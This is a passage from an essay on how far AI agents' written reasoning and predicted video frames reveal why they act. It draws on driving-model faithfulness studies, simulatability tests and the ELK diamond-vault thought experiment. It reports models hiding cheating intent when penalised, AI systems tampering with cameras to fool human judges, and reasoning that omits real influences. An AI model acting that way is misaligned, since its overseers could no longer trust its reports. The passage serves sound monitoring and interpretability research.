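The necessity argument is not very strong for an agent that handles cups. A person chooses between the handle and the rim in about a second, and any capable model could probably make that choice without writing out steps. Robots often run much smaller models than Astra, and smaller models have to write more, but writing is still probably least necessary before a simple movement.

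### Cars that write before they drive

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, July 2026) studies this kind of text in self-driving cars. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes some reasoning and produces a movement, here the path the car should follow. The paper distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose the path. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For instance, practice at describing the road might improve a model's ability to recognize what is on it, even if the description doesn't affect the steering.

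The researchers first compared two versions of Alpamayo, a family of driving models from NVIDIA. One had learned by copying annotated demonstrations, and the other had also gone through reinforcement learning. For 200 driving scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions' written reasoning differed in substance and whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's path was closer to the one the human driver had taken.

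Reinforcement learning improved the steering most reliably where it had also improved the text. But it often improved the driving where the text had barely changed and didn't fit the scene, and even where the earlier version's text was better. Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive, which is fair given the sample size and single annotator. The car could also have been following the same text more skilfully, since "Slow down for the pedestrian" leaves open how hard to brake and when. Showing whether the car was following the text would require changing the text and checking whether the driving changed too.

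### Checking that text and path agree

Foutter and colleagues next built a critic called Pinocchio, a model that looks for contradictions. They had their own driving model write in three stages: a description of the scene, a justification for the move, and a short label for the move, such as "yield" or "turn right". The critic checks five links:

1. Does the description fit the camera image?
2. Does the justification follow from the description?
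3. Does the label follow from the justification?
4. Does the path carry out the label?
5. Does the path fit the justification?

A text counts as consistent only if it passes all five. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labeled the critic's training data. Its labels matched the majority of four human annotators on between 87% and 95% of examples, depending on the link. The critic then supplied part of the reward while the driving model trained on about 100,000 scenes from the United States. The researchers tested this driving model and versions trained on other rewards on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

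| Training | Fully consistent texts | Path error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations only | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Reward for an accurate path | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Reward for reasoning that matches an expert's | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Rewards for an accurate path and the critic's approval | 61.4% | 4.32 |

The critic raised consistency by 18 points over the reward for accuracy alone, and the path error grew by about 4%. Its lead over the reward for expert-like reasoning is only 3.9 points. Some of that lead may not be real, because Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and scored the results, so a driving model that had learned what Gemini tends to score highly would do well on this test. The critic helped most with the last two links, which connect the text to the path. The reward for expert-like reasoning did better on the first two, which depend on seeing the scene correctly.

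The researchers also tried a reward based on interventions that used reasoning stored from other attempts. Only 43.9% of the resulting texts were consistent, about the same as with the reward for accuracy alone. Rewarding a model for how it responds to altered reasoning evidently doesn't ensure that its text and path agree.

Foutter and colleagues are clear that agreement isn't faithfulness. In their strict definition, a faithful model chooses its path entirely through its text. In the notation used earlier, with c for the text, this means that

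p(a | o, l, c) = p(a | c)

so that once the text is fixed, the camera image o and the instruction l make no further difference to the action a. If someone overwrote "keep to the lane" with "turn right", the car would have to turn right. They argue that a model of this kind would pass every check, since each stage would come from the one before it. Consistency is therefore necessary for faithfulness in their sense, and a contradiction shows that something has gone wrong.

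A match between the written reasoning and the action isn't sufficient to show that the reasoning guided the action, because a model can choose its path directly from the camera image and write a matching explanation alongside. Suppose a car brakes whenever it detects brake lights ahead. A pedestrian is also stepping off the kerb, and the car writes "slow down for the pedestrian". The description is correct, the justification follows from it, and the path carries it out. All five links hold, but the car would have braked just as hard without the pedestrian. Davidson made the same point about human action, where a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason.

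Even the claim of necessity holds only under their definition. If a car's vision network mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, the car may output "pedestrian ahead" and brake for that reason. The text fails the first check because there is no pedestrian, but it gives the actual reason the car braked, so it would be the most useful sentence in the record for someone investigating the incident.

### Putting a hazard in the road

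Testing the reason itself requires changing the scene the model sees. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (October 2026) describes two tests. The first changes the meaning of the written reasoning and measures the effect on the path. The second removes from the image an object that the reasoning relied on, then has the model write and drive again. In the last example, removing the pedestrian would show that the car's stated reason was false.

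Foutter and colleagues instead used Gemini to add a hazard to each of 66 German scenes, such as a fire on the road, a car coming the wrong way or a falling cyclist. Gemini then judged whether the text and the path were each appropriate responses to the hazard, and whether the two matched, meaning that the text identified the hazard and correctly gave it as the reason for the manoeuvre.

The model trained with the critic met the combined standard in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The paper presents this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but with only 66 scenes, the difference is about five scenes versus three. For example, when a cyclist was added to one scene, the version trained only for an accurate path wrote that it should slow down but sped up, and Alpamayo wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing. The model trained with the critic wrote about the cyclist and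 braked.

The critic-trained model's path responded appropriately to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes, or about 21, and its text did so in 18.2%, or about 12. The text correctly explained the path in only about 5 scenes. So in roughly 16 scenes, the car responded appropriately without a matching written explanation. In some of these, the car may have slowed down by coincidence. In any scenes where it didn't, the fire or the cyclist was a real reason for the manoeuvre, and someone relying on the car's text would have missed it.

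## How much each record tells an observer

A car can brake for a cyclist without mentioning the cyclist in its written reasoning, and a robot's rendered future can show a 12-millimetre gap that didn't affect its choice of path. Neither kind of record is always reliable or always unreliable, so it helps to ask how much a particular sentence or picture should change an observer's mind about a particular question.

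Bayes' rule puts both records on one scale. Suppose an observer thinks that a claim about the robot is as likely to be true as false. Let p be the probability that a certain record would appear if the claim were true, and q the probability that it would appear if the claim were false. After seeing the record, the observer should believe the claim with probability p/(p + q). The numbers below are illustrations, not measurements:

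| Claim | Record | p | q | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is avoiding the child, not the wet floor | Frames of the long route | 0.62 | 0.62 | 50% |
| The same | The sentence "keep clear of the child" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |
| The same, after training to sound considerate | The same sentence | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% |
| The robot expects to knock over a vase | Frames of the vase falling | 0.9 | 0.05 | 95% |

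The frames of the detour don't help, because the detour is equally likely under either penalty. The sentence helps a good deal as long as robots that are avoiding water seldom write it. If engineers then train the robots to sound considerate, the ones avoiding water may write it too, which would make it much weaker evidence. An observer who hadn't heard about the training would still consider the claim 80% likely.

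An observer learns more about the vase from the frames than from a written plan. The plan probably wouldn't mention the vase whatever the world model predicted, so reading it leaves the observer's belief in the collision at 50%. If the frames show the vase still standing, that belief drops to about 10%, or 0.1/(0.1 + 0.95), so the frames are informative even when they show no collision.

The observer doesn't know p and q. To estimate them, an engineer would need one group of robots known to avoid children and another known to avoid water, and would count how often each group writes the sentence. The agents that ran past the coin show how hard this is to know, even for someone who wrote the reward function. Another approach is to test whether the record helps people predict what the agent does.

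### Predicting the agent's next choice

Simulatability is how much a record helps an observer predict what a system would do in a changed situation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues introduced a score for it, normalized simulatability gain, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). In October 2026, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues used the score in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* to test whether models that learn to reason more briefly also write less informative text.

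In one of their tasks, a model reads a patient's description, writes its reasoning and answers whether the patient has diabetes. A second model, the predictor, sees the description and the answer. It then reads about a similar real patient and guesses what the first model will answer this time. It guesses once without the first model's reasoning and once with it. The score is

(accuracy with the text − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

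A score of 100% means that the text removed every error, 0% means that it made no difference, and a negative score means that it misled the predictor. For Olmo3-7B, the text raised accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9% across seven tasks, a score of 38%. The scores for two other models were 30% and 33%.

These scores could not have reached 100% with any text, because the models sometimes answer the same question differently. If a model picks an answer 60% of the time, even someone who knows this will be wrong 40% of the time. Lewis-Lim and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and estimated that a perfect predictor would have scored between 64% and 73%. The written reasoning therefore supplied about half of what any record could have supplied.

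Training for brevity lowered the score in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the models became less consistent. At first, Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others, and it described glucose as the deciding factor in its text. After one type of training, it answered yes in about half of the samples for prediabetic patients and a quarter of those for patients with normal glucose. Its score on this task fell from 77% to 12%. The text still presented glucose as the main factor, so a reader could not have learned from it that the model had stopped following its rule reliably.

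The original models' reasoning improved the predictors' accuracy on average, but lowered it by 2 to 3 points when the change in the patient's details changed the models' answers. The reasoning must therefore have helped mainly by showing when an answer would stay the same. This is a serious weakness, because a reason is something that would change the choice. In one example, two patients differed only in genetic risk, and Olmo3-7B answered no for the one at low risk and yes for the one at medium risk. Its reasoning about the low-risk patient discounted genetic risk and settled on glucose. All three predictors that read this reasoning wrongly guessed that the other answer would also be no, while all three that hadn't read it guessed correctly.

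Mayne and colleagues found scores between 11% and 37% for 18 models. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

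The same test would work on rendered futures. An experimenter would show an observer the starting scene and the route the robot took, then describe a changed scene, such as the same room with a dry floor, and ask which route the robot would take there. The observer would answer with and without the rendered future of the original trip. The robot would then choose a route in the changed scene, and the experimenter would check the observer's answers against that choice. The experimenter would have to withhold any frames rendered from the changed scene, because they would show the observer which route the robot chose.

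Suppose half the robots avoid children, half avoid water, and all of them reliably take their best route. If the floor is dry and the child is still in place, only the robots that avoid children take the long route. An observer who knows about a robot's first detour will predict its new route correctly half the time. Frames of that detour add nothing, so their score is 0. With the sentence from the table, the observer is right 80% of the time, for a score of (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. After the training to sound considerate, the observer is right only 60% of the time and the score falls to 0.2.

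The frames would be more useful for other questions. For example, an observer could measure the arm's path in the picture to judge whether the arm would still hit the vase if it stood ten centimetres further back. Mayne and colleagues stress that the quality of the test depends on which changed situations are chosen, and here that choice could determine which record does better. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* used both people and language models to test written explanations. A test of frames should also use both, since a network might pick up details that people miss.

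### Judging the outcome instead

Observers may not need the robot's reasons if they can see what an action will lead to, because they can then accept or reject the result. In *World Models*, a lecture on the systems that the company AMI Labs is building, LeCun (2026) describes a planner whose "guardrail objectives" enforce safety constraints on the predicted states. Nothing in the design requires the system to state a reason, though LeCun doesn't argue that reasons are useless.

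The argument that outcomes are enough has five premises:

1. The prediction covers every consequence that matters.
2. The prediction is accurate for the action the agent is about to take.
3. Whoever judges the prediction can tell a bad outcome from a good one.
4. The agent acts on the judgement.
5. The observer has to decide only about this action.

Sometimes all five hold well enough. The Safe-Guard check described earlier rejects a robot's proposed movements partly based on the images predicted for them. Shan and colleagues tested the check on a real robot arm in 60 hazardous situations, and it reduced the number that ended in a hazard from 43 to 6. If a knife is about to touch someone's hand, the robot should stop, whatever its reason for moving the knife.

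The outcomes that Shan and colleagues picture in their examples are only 0.64 seconds away. A robot that puts a cup on the very edge of a table could pass a check over that period, even though the cup will fall when someone brushes against the table ten minutes later. LeCun notes that long-range predictions can stay accurate only by giving up detail, so a forecast for ten minutes ahead might include a cup on the table but not its distance from the edge. Harm can also happen out of view, as when a robot tidies away a cloth and drops it on a hot hob behind the camera. A written plan has no fixed time limit or field of view. A reader who found "Leave the cup at the edge so the arm can reach it later" in the plan would be alerted to the danger before any frame showed a fall.

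Accuracy is hardest to guarantee for the action the agent selects. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a search can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. If a world model evaluates thousands of movements and wrongly predicts excellent outcomes for a few, the planner will tend to pick those.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that even reliable predictions may not shape a language-model agent's decisions as intended. Safe-Guard avoids this problem because its software makes the robot retreat whenever the risk score is too high.

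A defender of rendered futures can reply to the last premise that the check will run again in every new situation. If the robot later meets the child on a dry floor, someone can judge the new prediction then, without knowing why the robot took the first detour. This is a good reply if someone checks the robot before every movement. But people also have to make some decisions in advance, such as whether to let the robot work in a nursery at all. A reason the observer could trust would answer that question, but a hundred acceptable trips through rooms where children stand only on wet patches would not.

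### The diamond in the vault

The third premise, that a judge can recognise a bad outcome, can be false even when the prediction is perfect. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) show this with a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. A diamond sits in a building full of sensors and machinery that people don't know how to operate, so an AI system controls the building. The system's predictor uses camera footage and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show. People judge the predicted footage, and the system searches for actions whose footage they would approve of.

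Some of those actions will keep thieves out. Others will let the diamond be taken and leave a fake in its place, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The predicted footage can be identical in each case, and it is correct because the camera will show a diamond even when the real one is gone.

In the table's terms, the claim is that the diamond is safe. With an ordinary thief and no search for plans with good footage, footage of a diamond would be strong evidence for the claim, because it would rarely appear after a theft. But a search for plans whose footage people approve of can find them whether or not the diamond stays. If every plan it returns has such footage, q rises to 1, the same as p, and the observer learns nothing from the footage about whether the diamond is safe.

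More cameras would make tampering harder. Christiano and colleagues think adding them is sensible but don't want to rely on it, since a capable enough system might find a way around them all. They also think it would be dangerous for people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, or it could not have predicted the footage so accurately. The paper therefore considers adding a "reporter", a part of the network trained to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on simple situations where they were sure of the answers. Ideally, it would become a direct translator, which turns what the predictor represents into words. But it might become a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would conclude from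 the footage.

The direct translator and the human simulator would both get every training question right. If the labellers ever made a mistake, the human simulator would score higher, because it would reproduce the mistake. If someone tampered undetectably, the direct translator would answer that the diamond was gone, and the human simulator would answer that it was still there. So putting the record into words doesn't by itself solve the problem with the pictures.

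The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe one idea for telling an honest reporter from a human simulator. Reporters are rewarded if their answers differ between two worlds with identical footage, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator would give the same answer in both. But a reporter that always gave the wrong answer would also be rewarded, so the test doesn't guarantee honesty.

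The vault example assumes a system that can find plans too complicated for people to follow. A cup-carrying robot does not need that ability, but a milder version of the problem can arise in much less capable systems. If people judge a tidying robot by predicted frames of the living room, pushing everything behind the sofa will look as good as putting it away.

### Convincing video, poor decisions

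In the vault, the predicted footage matches what the camera will show. Real video models often get even that wrong, and a wrong prediction may look as good as a correct one. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) compared how good a world model's videos looked with how good the resulting decisions were.

In one example, a planner has to move the tip of a simulated robot arm to a target. One world model generates a sharp video of the tip reaching the target, but the arm misses when it carries out the action. Another model's video shows a blurred, ghostly arm, but the planner using that model picks the best action available.

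To see whether this was typical, the researchers measured regret, or how much worse the chosen action is than the best one available. The best action scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average. In a simulated task of pushing blocks around a table, they ranked decisions by the PSNR of their videos, the same pixel-by-pixel measure of accuracy that the GreenWAM team used. The 22% of decisions with the highest-scoring videos had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest. For any one trained model, PSNR was essentially unrelated to regret.

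Kim and colleagues found a useful warning sign outside the video. They combined an estimate of the model's errors with a measure of how well its training data covered the actions being considered. The 22% of decisions that passed this test had an average regret of 0.06, against 0.38 for those that failed. A model that draws realistic arms because it has seen thousands of them still can't predict the effect of a push it has hardly ever seen. When the necessary actions were very rare in the training data, considering more than 16 candidate actions didn't reduce regret any further.

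Most of these experiments used a small video model with 28 million parameters, although the test of data coverage also worked with a much larger pretrained model. The results concern how well the frames show what will happen, not how well they show what the robot expects. Frames of a vase falling can be strong evidence that the robot's model predicts a fall, even if the vase is actually out of reach. But an observer shouldn't rely on the sharpness of the frames to judge whether the vase is in danger.

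### Training a record to please its judge

Rewarding a robot for sounding considerate, searching for footage that people approve of, and training a reporter on people's answers all favour records that satisfy a judge, and such records can be false. The better the process gets at satisfying the judge, the more often it will produce a convincing record when the claim that record supports is false.

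Penalising bad reasoning can make the written text look better to the judge but less useful to everyone else. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues, in which models were cheating to earn rewards. When the researchers penalised signs of cheating in the written reasoning, the models learned to hide their intent and kept cheating.

Training that scores written reasoning only on its length can still make it reveal less about what influenced the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added misleading remarks to medical questions, such as a claim that most of the doctor's colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. When Qwen3-4B gave that answer, its reasoning mentioned the colleagues only as agreeing with a clinical argument in 11% of cases before training and 37% after training with the tightest length target. But when the influence was a user's own opinions, the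 models usually still acknowledged it, even when their reasoning was up to 70% shorter.

People can give plausible but untrue reasons for their choices without being trained to. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually all denied that it could have had an effect.

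Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and they usually soon thought of attaching a weight to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third reported that the hint had helped, even after persistent questioning. Maier had first shown some of the people a different hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which he had found didn't help. All of them credited the twirling weight and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

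Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their choices by judging which causes would be plausible, rather than by remembering how they chose. Such explanations are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. The human simulator does something similar when it works out what a person would believe.

If this view is right, an outsider should be able to explain a choice about as well as the person who made it. Mayne and colleagues tested the equivalent for language models by replacing each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The replacements scored between 28% and 33%, depending on the model family, and the originals between 30% and 36%. The originals scored higher in every family, which is some evidence of self-knowledge, but most of the benefit came from information that any competent outsider could have supplied.

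People seem to report their reasons more accurately than Nisbett and Wilson's examples suggest, at least for some choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people choose 100 times between homes to rent or films to watch, each with nine features, and then say how much each feature had mattered. In three studies, their answers had average correlations of 0.57 to 0.86 with the weights that best explained their choices. Their answers were also more accurate than those of observers who had seen all the choices.

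These findings are compatible. Both people and models may report well on features they are supposed to weigh, such as the size of a home, and badly on influences that don't look like reasons, such as the position of some stockings. The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection by arguing that its proper target is the process of deciding, not the causes of that process. By that standard the shoppers may still have known their own minds, but an engineer needs to know about causes too, whether the position of a stocking or the shadow that made a robot avoid a handle.

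### Checking text against frames

Text and frames have different weaknesses, so an observer can use each to check the other. If a robot writes "keep clear of the child" but its frames show it brushing past the child, the sentence may be false, the robot may be planning badly, or the decoder may have drawn the child in the wrong place. An engineer can't tell which from the contradiction alone, but knows where to look.

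An observer can also use the text to design an experiment. If "keep clear of the child" is the real reason, removing the child from the scene should change the route. An engineer can check this in newly rendered frames without moving the robot, as long as the robot reliably does what it renders.

Agreement between the text and the frames is harder to interpret, because its weight depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose the text states that the path is free of glasses and the frames show the same. Each would indicate a clear path with probability 0.9 if the path were clear and 0.2 if it weren't. If the observer starts from even odds, either record alone would raise their belief that the path is clear to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. The two together would raise it to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.04), or 95%, if their errors were independent.

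But when one model produces both records, their errors may not be independent. If its encoder misses a glass, the glass will be missing from both the text and the frames. In the extreme case, the records are always right or wrong together, so the second adds no information and the observer's belief stays at 82%. The vault's human simulator is an example, because its answers come from the predicted footage and would agree with it even if diamonds had been stolen.

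Rewarding a model for agreement between its text and its frames weakens the check further, because the model could learn to adjust either one to match the other. Contradictions would then become rarer without either record becoming more accurate.

Evidence from outside the model is more useful. Safe-Guard is only partly independent. It evaluates futures generated by the robot's own video network, but it also receives the current camera images, so it might detect a glass that the generated future omits. A camera that the robot's model doesn't use, or a forecast from a separately trained world model, would be a stronger check, although two models trained on similar videos might still miss the same glass.
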